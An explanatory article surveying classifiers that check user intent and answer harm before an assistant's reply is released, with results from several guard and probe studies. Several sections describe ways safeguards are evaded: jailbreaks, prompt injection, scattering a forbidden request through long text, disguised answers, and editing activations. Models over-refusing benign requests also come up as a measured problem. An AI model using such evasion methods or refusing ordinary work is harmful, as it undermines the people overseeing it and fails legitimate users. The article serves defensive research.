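# Checking user intent and harmful content before a language model's answer is released

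## What the checks must decide, and why one is not enough

A large language model that can draft a polite payment reminder can also draft a fraudulent one. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training fails often enough that companies usually add further safeguards to deployed models. Most of these are classifiers, programs (often smaller language models) that read a text and return a label or a score. Before an answer is released, an intent check must assess what the user is trying to achieve, and a harm check must assess whether the draft answer would help someone cause harm.

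Phishing, which means impersonating a trusted sender to steal passwords or money, is a useful example because an honest user and a criminal can ask for the same email.

### The path of one request

Suppose a security officer asks a company's assistant for a fake password-reset email to test the staff. An input classifier scores the request before the main model answers. If the score is too high, the system sends a standard refusal. Otherwise the main model writes a draft, which may itself be a refusal. A second classifier then checks the draft. This can be an output classifier, which sees only the draft, or an exchange classifier, which judges the request and draft together. The system then releases the draft or replaces it with a refusal.

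Designs vary. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) test an input step that adds safety instructions around every request without judging any of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic run the second check while the model is still writing, so the system can cut off an answer partway through.

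In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a pipeline built around a small open model with 970 requests, 720 of them labelled harmful. The input classifier blocked 662 requests. The model refused 15 of the remaining 308 and drafted answers to the other 293. Only the 79 drafts whose requests had received a middling score went to the output check, which blocked 13. The user received the remaining 280 answers, 240 to harmless requests and 40 to requests labelled harmful.

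An intent check can run after the model drafts an answer and use the draft as evidence, so a check's position does not determine what it checks. The three-role verifier in *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) checks intent this way.

### Intent and harm come apart

| | Answer would not help a scammer | Answer would help a scammer |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate purpose** | An employee asks how to spot phishing and gets a list of warning signs. | A security team asks for a realistic fake email for a staff exercise and gets one. |
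| **Harmful purpose** | A scammer asks for a fake bank email and gets a refusal or general advice about fraud. | A scammer asks for a fake bank email and gets one. |

The system should release the list of warning signs and block the scammer's email. It can also release the harmless reply to the scammer, though the operator may want a record of the attempt. The staff exercise is the hard case because its email may match the scammer's word for word. A request like this is dual-use, meaning that whether its answer is harmful depends on who asks and why.

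Models very often give harmless replies to suspect requests. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 request-answer pairs from seven open models for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. At least 93% of the answers to requests labelled malicious were safe. The request's label matched the answer's label in 50.46% of pairs, hardly better than chance. Of 6,000 requests, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one model and only 18 drew one from all seven, so the request's label is not enough to predict how a particular model will respond.

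Part of this gap is a matter of definition. In two of the four datasets that supplied the requests, "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions, which need not be dangerous. Mishra and colleagues also count every rejected request that would have received a safe answer as help lost to a user. That is fair when an honest person is mislabeled, but less persuasive when a scammer would only have received a refusal anyway.

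### What the operator and the attacker can see

The operator sees the request, the earlier conversation, the draft and every score. An operator running its own model can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and Anthropic uses these in its checks. An operator renting a model from another company has only the text, and Thota and colleagues design for that situation. Neither operator can see the user's purpose. They can't confirm from the text that a staff exercise is really scheduled or that the "security officer" works in security, so an intent check is always an inference from what the user chose to write.

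In the attack model of Bayoumi and colleagues, an outside attacker knows the purpose and can submit requests and read the replies, but cannot see the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions or the name of the defence. If a draft is blocked, the attacker sees an ordinary refusal. Thota and colleagues also consider a better-informed attacker who knows that separate intent and harm checks exist, but not their instructions or verdicts. That seems the more prudent assumption, because companies publish papers about how their defences work.

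### Scoring a defence

Take 200 invented exchanges about phishing, and suppose that someone who knows every user's real purpose has labelled them.

| Exchange | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest question about warning signs | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Honest request for a staff exercise | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Scam attempt, harmless draft | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Scam attempt, usable scam in the draft | 36 | 4 | 40 |

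- **Recall** is the share of harmful exchanges that the defence catches: 36 of 40, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of blocked exchanges that were really harmful: 36 of 43, or 84%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.84 × 0.90 / (0.84 + 0.90), or about 0.87. Researchers usually compute it with "harmful" as the class to detect, as Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, do.
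- **False positive rate** is the share of legitimate exchanges that the defence wrongly blocks: 7 of 140, or 5%.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of harmful attempts that end with a harmful answer reaching the user: 4 of 60, or about 7%. The denominator includes the 20 attempts that the model itself turned into something harmless.

The false positive rate depends heavily on which legitimate requests a test contains. All seven mistakes were on the 30 staff exercise requests, a rate of 23% for that group. XSTest, a widely used test set, has 250 safe requests worded to resemble dangerous ones. Bayoumi and colleagues warn that false positive rates measured on XSTest are therefore much higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

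Even when a defence's recall and false positive rate stay fixed, its precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. About 3.6% of the pairs in Mishra and colleagues' data were harmful. At that rate, a defence with the same 90% recall and 5% false positive rate would have a precision of about 40%, so most of what it blocked would be legitimate.

Attack success rates are the hardest to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such a rate is meaningful only if we specify who judges success, which harmful goals are tested, and rules such as the number of tries. The number of tries alone can change the result greatly. If the 60 scam attempts were six goals tried ten times each, and the four successful emails were for four different goals, the success rate would be 67% per goal but 7% per attempt.

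How replies are judged also matters. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any reply to a request labelled harmful as an answer unless it was empty or software recognised it as a refusal. One of them read 40 of these answers from the unprotected model and found that six were safe.

### What a check on one side misses

Recent tests sort attacks into five categories. For each category, Thota and colleagues measured how much worse their verifier performed when it could read only the request or only the answer. The last three columns are F1 scores.

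| Category | What the attacker wants | Request only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | To phrase a request so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should block | 0.912 | 0.887 | 0.961 |
| Prompt injection | To override the application's instructions with planted ones | 0.846 | 0.811 | 0.934 |
| Phishing | Deceptive emails, web pages or scam messages | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.981 |
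| Malicious code | Working software for theft, intrusion or sabotage | 0.821 | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Harmful content | Hate, harassment or dangerous instructions | 0.901 | 0.926 | 0.958 |

The categories overlap, since an attacker can use a jailbreak (a method) to get a phishing email (a product). Prompt injection complicates the idea of intent, because the user may be innocent. Someone outside the conversation may have planted the malicious instruction in a web page or document that the user asked the assistant to read.

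Checking both the request and the answer helped in every category, but which one was more useful on its own varied. The answer was better evidence for malicious code, where a request can look like ordinary programming help until the code appears, while the request was more useful for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Phishing gained least from checking both, although it is the standard example of evidence split between the request and the answer. The attack prompts in that test were written to produce phishing sites and emails, so we can probably learn little from the result about genuine phishing exercises for staff.

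Reading both the request and the answer does not help much if the check judges only intent or only harm. In a separate comparison by Thota and colleagues, every version read both texts. The version that judged only intent caught 77.9% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocked 10.8% of legitimate but risky-looking ones. The version that judged only harm caught 89.1% but wrongly blocked 17.2%. One would expect this pattern from the phishing table, since a benign cover story can fool the intent check and a harm check has trouble telling the staff exercise from the scam.

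Cognetti and Krishnamachari found the same weakness in an output classifier that never received the request. Adding it to their pipeline blocked seven more answers to requests labelled harmful, but also six answers to legitimate requests, including a question about judo technique. Classifiers that see only the request can also block safe content. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on request-answer pairs, then tested them with the answers hidden. More than half of what four of them blocked was safe. With the answers restored, the precision of those four rose from between 0.46 and 0.49 to between 0.58 and 0.64. Classifiers trained on requests alone might have done better, but the study did not include any.

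Attackers can also split the evidence between the request and the answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers did this to Anthropic's earlier system, which paired an input classifier with an output classifier. Some scattered a forbidden request through a long harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to answer in disguised terms that looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. The researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. Two is too few for a reliable ratio, and the systems protected different models, but the improvement is consistent with the explanation that the old classifiers failed because each judged only one side of the exchange.

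### From Llama Guard to present systems

The first safeguards for chatbots drew on social media moderation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explained why the available tools were a poor fit. None distinguished between users, who mostly make requests, and assistants, which mostly respond to them. Each tool also enforced a fixed policy that developers could not change and relied on a small model. The team, at Meta, adapted a seven-billion-parameter language model using 13,997 requests and answers labelled by in-house specialists. The model takes the safety policy as part of its input and has separate instructions for judging requests and answers. To the team's knowledge, nobody had treated these as two tasks before.

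*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a third label for whether the model had refused. A harm label can't show this. If a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a refusal and a correct answer are equally harmless, but only the answer is useful. When used to filter both requests and answers, WildGuard cut the attack success rate against one open model from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of benign requests rose from zero to 0.4%. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, the attack success rate was 53.1%. The comparison probably favors WildGuard, because the test requests came from the same project whose method produced WildGuard's adversarial training examples. The test was also fixed, with no attacker adapting to the filter.

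Ferrao and colleagues survey several later kinds of guard: models that reason in writing before giving a verdict, guards that moderate during generation, small fast classifiers, and systems that combine outside classifiers with readings of the main model's activations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes deployed classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review.

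Anthropic's current design combines an exchange classifier with activation readings. Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on live traffic, while the company's previous system refused 0.38%. Some of that 0.05% will have been flagged correctly, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged is lower. But the work concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about. Requests for fake emails for staff training are much more common, and there is no reason to expect such a low rate from a system that has to check them.

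## Building the intent check

If an intent check returns only a label, nobody can tell whether it correctly identified what the user wanted. Several research groups therefore have a model write down the user's goal before it judges the request. If a scammer asks for a fake bank email, the model might write "get an email that tricks customers into giving up their passwords", regardless of the reason the scammer gave.

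This should help because models refuse a harmful aim far more reliably when it is stated outright. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares harmful requests that appear whole with the same requests broken into fragments. Models responded safely to the whole requests 100% of the time on average, and 95% of the time in a context of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They responded safely much less often when they had to infer the aim from fragments.

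### Asking for the goal first

The early version of this idea needed two prompts and no training. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) first asked the model to identify the essential intention of the request, paying attention to safety, ethics and legality. They then asked the same model to answer with that intention in mind and follow its safety policy. Across eight models, the average attack success rate fell by 48.2 percentage points, from about 51% to about 2%.

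Intention Analysis combines a stated goal with a safety reminder, and tests on Vicuna-7B, an early open model, suggest that the reminder explains only part of its effect. Attacks on that model succeeded 79% of the time with no defence, 48% with a safety reminder alone, and under 3% with Intention Analysis. Asking the model directly whether the request was harmful worked almost exactly as well as the reminder alone. On GPT-3.5, only 4% of attacks succeeded without a defence, so all the defences looked good.

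The extra step increased the time per request from 6.1 to 8.3 seconds for GPT-3.5 and from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds for Vicuna-7B. The effect on helpfulness was mixed, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as preserving it. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, Llama 3 8B fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B from 86.4% to 78.6%, while Vicuna-13B improved slightly.

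### Training a model to state the goal

Prompting works only if the model can already recognize a disguised harmful request. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) tried to teach that skill with a method called Intent-FT. They paired each of 100 disguised harmful requests with a plain version. A larger model received both versions, explained how the disguised one led to the goal stated in the plain one, and wrote a safe reply. The model in training received only the disguised request and learned to produce the explanation and the reply.

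The researchers added 500 harmless requests, also with stated goals, so that the model would not learn to treat stating a goal as the first step of a refusal. They also kept verdicts such as "harmful" out of the stated goals, because a mistaken verdict would have made a refusal more likely in the rest of the answer.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, of two automated attacks that keep improving a request until their search budget runs out. The attacks differ, so comparing the rows doesn't show the effect of a larger budget.

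| Model | Search budget | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 90 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 | 99 | 89 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 99 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3 | 98 | 60 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 63 | 48 | 0 |

Intention Analysis barely protected Qwen. Intent-FT did better in every case, and no attack in the study succeeded against it more than half the time. But an attack counted as successful only if a judge model gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score of 10. Where 49% of attacks on Qwen succeeded, the average score was 7.5, so many of the attacks counted as failures probably still produced something harmful.

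On XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often after Intent-FT than with no defence. One test question asks how to "smash" an exam. The trained model interpreted this as doing well, while models with other defences refused or treated the question as being about cheating.

A model that correctly states the user's goal may still fail to act on that knowledge. Yeo and colleagues gave untrained models attacks that had previously succeeded against them, along with goals written by their trained models. GPT-4.1-mini then resisted nearly all of the attacks, but many still worked on Qwen. In another test, they fine-tuned models on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. With Intention Analysis, a model fine-tuned this way could still recognise that a request was harmful and then answer it anyway.

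This supports using a separate intent check, because the main model's willingness to comply matters much less if an outside program blocks the request. A separate check does not protect open models, since their users can remove it. Even Intent-FT's built-in protection failed in a large share of cases when attackers could edit the model's activations. However, the edited models also answered questions about hazardous subjects less accurately.

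### Grading and rewriting requests

A separate check can also do more than block or allow a request. In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model that reasons about the user's intent and then gives the request one of four grades: completely unharmful, borderline unharmful, borderline harmful or completely harmful. The system refuses only completely harmful requests. If a request is borderline harmful, the guard writes a safer version and sends that to the main model. It can also reword harmless requests to make them clearer, though operators can turn this off.

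The training set had about 163,000 requests, with reasoning, grades and rewrites from DeepSeek-V3. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. They added together five scores, for the format, the grade, and the rewrite's safety, usefulness and length. Most near misses on the grade earned half credit.

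The largest version of IntentionReasoner had an F1 of 99.4 across six test sets, against 77.9 for the best of the earlier guards, but the comparison is much too generous to IntentionReasoner. An ordinary guard is counted as wrong whenever it calls a harmless request harmful, while IntentionReasoner was counted as wrong only if it gave the request the most severe grade. It could call a harmless request "borderline harmful", rewrite it and still be counted as correct. WildGuard, which judged whether rewrites of harmful requests were safe, had also supplied the safety score during training.

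A second test is more convincing because it evaluated the main model's final answers. Shen and colleagues ran five attacks on 50 harmful requests. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, 74.4% of attacks succeeded without a guard, 5.6% with WildGuard and 0.4% with the largest IntentionReasoner. The smaller versions let through 2.8% and 4.8%, close to WildGuard's rate. The researchers appear to have prepared the attacks without the guard, so the results give little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

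Rewriting also has a drawback for honest users. A security officer who needs a realistic fake email may get a bland one and may not find out why.

### Goals written by people

In Intent-FT and IntentionReasoner, a language model wrote the goals used for training. Ferrao and colleagues had people write them instead. To find hard cases for their dataset, AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety), they trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, and ran them on the rest. They kept only requests whose average probability of harm across the three classifiers was between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these are labeled adversarial in WildGuardMix, meaning that someone wrote them to get around safeguards.

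Six university students then read the requests without seeing the original labels. For each request, they wrote one sentence describing what the user was trying to obtain and graded the request on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. Their instructions were to infer the goal only from the text, leave out any description of the disguise, and flag requests that made no sense. The median annotation took 57 seconds, and the median goal was 11 words long. After filtering, 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests remained.

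The students' goals were closer in meaning to one another (average similarity 0.62) than to goals written by Llama-3.1-8B (0.50). This is some evidence that a small model can't supply its own training goals for requests this difficult.

### Four ways to train on the same goals

Ferrao and colleagues used AIMS in four training regimes.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to write the goal and then the label, as the annotators did. On two validation sets, this gave an F1 of 0.750. Training the same model to write only the label gave 0.668, and prompting a model without this fine-tuning to reason step by step gave at most 0.687.

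**Preference learning** shows the model a good and a bad output for the same request. The good output is the human annotation, and the bad one is a goal that the fine-tuned model proposed. The researchers tried two kinds of bad output. In the first, the mistaken goal led to the wrong label. In the second, the label was right but the goal misrepresented what the user wanted.

In distillation, a large model writes out reasoning for a smaller one to imitate. The researchers compared reasoning with no stated goal, with a goal from the large model, and with the human goal. Including either kind of goal worked better than including none in 9 of 12 pairings of large and small models.

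**Reinforcement learning** had the model write 16 outputs for each request, each with reasoning, a goal and a label. Training then favoured the outputs that scored above the group's average. The score is a product:

reward = format × label × length × intent

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if clean, 0.5 with a little stray text, 0.1 if rambling, 0 if unreadable |
| Label | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
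| Length | 1 if the goal is 50% to 150% as long as the human one, otherwise 0.5 |
| Intent | 1, 0.5 or 0.1 for a good, decent or bad match with the human goal |

Suppose a scammer hides a request for a fake bank email inside a short story. An output that identifies the real goal and labels the request harmful scores 1. An output that labels it harmful but gives the goal as "write a story about a bank" scores 0.1, because the label is right but the goal is wrong. An output that identifies the real goal but labels the request safe scores 0. IntentionReasoner adds its component scores together, so an output with the wrong grade could still earn points for its format, rewrite and length.

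The next table shows the average F1 on five outside test sets, with the time per request where the researchers measured it.

| Model | Average F1 | Milliseconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training on AIMS | 0.749 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.792 | 4.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference learning | 0.812 | 5.52 |
| Gemma-3-12B, distillation | 0.822 | 33.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning, format and label terms only | 0.818 | |
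| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning, all four terms | 0.836 | 25.28 |
| GPT-5.4, no training on AIMS | 0.815 | |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing guard tested | 0.809 | 8.20 |

An eight-billion-parameter model trained on about a thousand requests thus beat GPT-5.4, a far larger general model. The most important comparison for stated goals is between two models that both had to write a goal, only one of which was rewarded for getting it right. The rewarded model scored 0.836 and the other 0.818, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap slightly (0.824 to 0.847 and 0.807 to 0.830). The extra reward raised F1 from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, but lowered it on two of the other three sets. The rewarded model seems to have improved mostly on ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound alarming.

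The preference learning result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers repeated the procedure with ten different sets of rejected goals and reported the run that did best on the validation data. Across all ten, the first kind of mistaken goal gave an average of 0.795 and the second 0.786, compared with 0.792 for the fine-tuned model they started from, so preference learning added almost nothing on average.

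Ferrao and colleagues measured speed by submitting all the test requests to one graphics processor as a single batch and dividing the total time by the number of requests. This is a sensible way to estimate running costs, but a user would wait longer than 25 milliseconds for a single answer, because the reinforcement-learned model has to write about 194 tokens, one after another, before it gives a label. The fine-tuned model writes about 18.

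### How far people agree

The F1 scores treat the test labels as correct, but people often disagree about whether a request is harmful. Researchers commonly measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who checked a sample of Mishra and colleagues' request-answer pairs gave the same label to 92.57% of them. Because most of the pairs were harmless, two people labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 78%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, which matters most when one label is rare. It was 0.664, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

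For AIMS, kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced the four grades to safe and harmful. If the two labels were equally common, that would mean agreement on a little over three quarters of requests. Ferrao and colleagues point out that most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. That is only partly reassuring, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours but get opposite labels.

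The annotators' labels also matched those in the source dataset, WildGuardMix, on only about 72% of requests. They changed the label from safe to harmful on 15.2% of requests, and from harmful to safe on 12.3%. Changes from safe to harmful were much more common for adversarial requests (18.7%) than for others (7.0%), as one would expect if disguised harmful requests had been mislabeled as safe in the original dataset.

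AIMS selected for difficult cases, so agreement between its annotators should be unusually low, but annotators of other datasets also disagree, though less. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set, individual annotators matched the dataset's label on 82.8% of requests that had been reworked as attacks. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that any two language models used as annotators give conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples, and that people probably disagree more. Agreement is even lower on subtler harms. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, average kappa was 0.31 for model answers.

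This limits how high an intent check can score. A classifier that reproduced the AIMS annotators' labels perfectly would still be marked wrong on more than a quarter of these requests when scored against the original labels. The limit is probably higher on the five outside test sets because they also contain easier requests, but disagreement over labels likely accounts for some of the gap between 0.836 and a perfect score.

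The reward has a similar limit, because it depends on a language model's judgment of how well each stated goal matched the human one. When the researchers checked 100 cases, the model agreed with an expert about which goals to reject 74% of the time (kappa 0.480), while a second person agreed with the expert 80% of the time (kappa 0.597).

Contested labels can still be useful. In one distillation experiment, the researchers changed only the annotations. The F1 was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and their stated goals. About half of the improvement came from relabelling the requests and half from stating the goal.

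### Cover stories and alarming words

Ferrao and colleagues also reviewed the mistakes of their fine-tuned Llama model, the baseline for the more elaborate regimes, and two kinds stood out.

The first was to accept a cover story. One request concerned a substance resembling a known poison, under the pretence of a lecture on something fictional. The baseline gave the cover story as the user's goal and labelled the request safe. After preference learning, the model mentioned the poison when it stated the user's goal, and labelled the request harmful. Where disguises were common, missed harm of this general kind made up most of the baseline's errors (64% on the AIMS validation set and 69% on WildGuardTest).

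The second error was to react to alarming words. One user asked whether the assistant was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities, which is a question about the rules. The baseline described the user's goal almost perfectly but still labeled it harmful, while the reinforcement-learned model described nearly the same goal and labeled it safe. Errors like this were more common on ToxicChat, where 52% of the baseline's mistakes were false alarms. Rewarding the goal and the label together might help with these errors, since the baseline had already identified the goal.

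Preference learning tended to fix errors caused by cover stories, and reinforcement learning tended to fix false alarms. For 66% of the baseline's errors on the AIMS set, 69% on WildGuardTest and 73% on ToxicChat, at least one of the newly trained models gave the correct answer. An operator could not get all of those corrections by running the models together, because the operator would not know which model was right when they disagreed.

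That leaves roughly 30% of the baseline's errors that no regime fixed. Some involved disguises that fooled every model. In others, the model described the goal reasonably well, and the right label was open to dispute. For example, a self-described civil engineer asked how to bring down a large old structure under controlled conditions. The request was annotated as harmful, but every model labeled it safe. It is hard to call this an obvious mistake, because the text can't settle whether the user is an engineer, and better reading alone won't solve the problem of false claims of permission. In a few of the remaining errors, the model flagged a harmless request, such as one for party-game dares.

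All the AIMS training requests came from one source dataset. Ferrao and colleagues tested their classifiers on several other datasets, but only on users' requests and not inside a complete assistant.

### Reading intent from activations

An operator that runs its own model can look for harmful intent without asking for a written goal. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with its own activations for every token. Many researchers have trained small detectors, called probes, on these activations. Most read a single layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, follow the request through all of them with a system called HERALD, which works as follows:

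1. For each layer, find the direction in the activations that best separates known harmful requests from known safe ones, allowing for the variation within each group.
2. When a new request arrives, take the activations at its last token and measure how closely they point in that direction. The measure is a cosine, from −1 to 1, and there is one for each layer.
3. Summarise this sequence in seven numbers, including its final value, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it first becomes high.
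4. Give the seven numbers to a tiny neural network with 288 parameters, which returns the verdict.

For harmful requests, the sequence typically starts near zero and climbs through the layers, while for harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. The calculations add a few millionths to the computation needed to process the request. The directions take up about 262 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter guard model.

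HERALD's best average F1 across eight test sets was 89.3, with the open model OLMo2-7B. The best of four separate guard models scored 87.8. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, HERALD scored 98.4 and the best guard scored 96.9. These figures average the F1 for harmful and harmless requests, so they are not comparable with the AIMS scores.

HERALD's advantage depends on the underlying model. With Llama, Mistral or Qwen, it averaged between 84.7 and 86.3, below the best guard, and also scored below that guard on WildJailbreak. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD won on WildJailbreak with every model, but their table shows a win only with OLMo2.

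Following all the layers helps less than one might expect. The final layer alone averaged 87.8 on OLMo2 and scored 96.3 on WildJailbreak. Even random directions scored 79.9. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a probe reading only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, but 83% and 84% on two other test sets. WildJailbreak may be an easy test for such detectors.

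HERALD did worst on material closer to ordinary use. With OLMo2, it trailed the best guard by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and by 8.4 on OpenAI's moderation set. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that harm in these sets is often implicit, and that HERALD's mainly English training data may not cover the range of styles. HERALD also flagged 3% to 6% of the everyday instructions in one harmless set, depending on the model, but almost no coding or mathematics questions. A crude evasion that could add up to 200 tokens cut F1 on one test from 86.3 to 81.5. The researchers leave open what an attacker who knew the learned directions could do.

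A more basic doubt is whether probes detect intent at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained single-layer probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar harmful requests, accuracy usually fell below 45% and sometimes to almost zero. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of the altered requests. They also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe requests, a more severe form of the AIMS baseline's problem with alarming words.

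HERALD holds up better than that, perhaps partly because its training data is broader. It scored between 90.8 and 95.8 on XSTest. When its directions came from one dataset and its test requests from another, its score with Llama fell from 97.6 to 84.9.

Asking a model to classify a request seems to help a probe detect harmful requests, even when nobody reads the model's answer. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's text and ran a probe at the end of the instruction. This raised the probe's AUC by up to about four points on types of attack missing from the training data. (AUC is the probability, here in percent, that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one.) Telling the model to choose between "malicious" and "benign" worked no better than using the unexplained labels "A" and "B", so David and Fomin do not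 claim that their probe detects real harmfulness.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many harmful requests when few false alarms are allowed. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a direction for harmful intent in 12 small models, with an average AUC of 0.982. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless requests, average recall was 79.7%. A nine-billion-parameter safety classifier with an AUC of 0.94 caught just 30% of harmful requests at the same false-positive rate. The direction worked equally well in models whose ability to refuse had been removed, so recognising harm and refusing it are at least partly separate inside the model, as the Intent-FT experiments also suggested. The test used only clean, single requests in English, with no attempt to disguise intent.

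## Building the harm check

A harm check examines the draft answer, which the operator can read in full, unlike the user's purpose. It assesses how much the text would help someone do harm (actionability) and how bad that harm would be (severity). The topic is a poor guide to either. For example, a history of bank fraud and a finished scam email share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but only the email could be sent to a victim as written.

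### Actionability and severity

OpenAI used to have its models refuse almost anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy that replaced this. An answer now counts as unsafe if it would make a harmful act substantially easier, for example by giving steps, solving a practical problem, revealing sensitive data or supplying ideas. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed help with stealing a car.

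The researchers graded severity separately, on a scale that combines the worst harm an answer could lead to with the chance of it happening.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst outcome is minor, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | Moderate harm is possible but unlikely |
| Moderate | Moderate harm is possible and has a real chance of happening |
| High | The worst outcome is severe, or moderate or severe harm is likely |

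Actionability and severity can vary independently. Complete instructions for a petty fraud are highly actionable but not very severe, while a vague remark about a weapon concerns a severe harm but helps nobody cause it.

Graders need explicit instructions not to judge harm by tone or topic. The five-point harm scale in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives higher scores to specific, operational detail that advances the harmful goal. An alarming subject does not raise the score, and harmful content scores no lower for being polite, framed as educational or badly written.

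Classifiers also have trouble telling harmful text from harmless text that resembles it. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report that an early version of their answer classifier flagged "coke" when it meant the drink and "shoot" when it meant photography. It also flagged legitimate answers close to the edge of a policy, such as explanations of a software weakness written for people who have to fix it. The second kind of mistake matters more because it affects users with a professional reason to ask.

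### The case for judging answers

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of judging motives with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks remotely, one worded neutrally and the other slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse based on apparent intent, answered the neutral request in full and refused the other. The refusal protected nobody, because a malicious user could reword the question and get the same information.

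Their alternative, safe-completion training, teaches the model to give as much help as the policy allows. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can come from doing the task or from offering a good alternative. Suppose that the policy forbids ready-made phishing emails, and that a security officer asks for one to test the staff. With invented scores, four possible drafts would compare like this:

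| Draft | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete email, ready to send | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| An outline with one usable passage | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Advice on planning the exercise and choosing a training service | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The officer gets useful advice, but not the email. A scammer who sends the same request gets the same advice, which is of little use for fraud, so the model does not need to identify which of them is asking.

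OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, training data and general ability. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Pair | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
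| Matched models | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness and a small gain in safety. In a separate automated evaluation on about 9,000 prompts, safety improved mainly on dual-use requests. On openly malicious requests about crime, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the model it was paired with, although Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra failures were mild.

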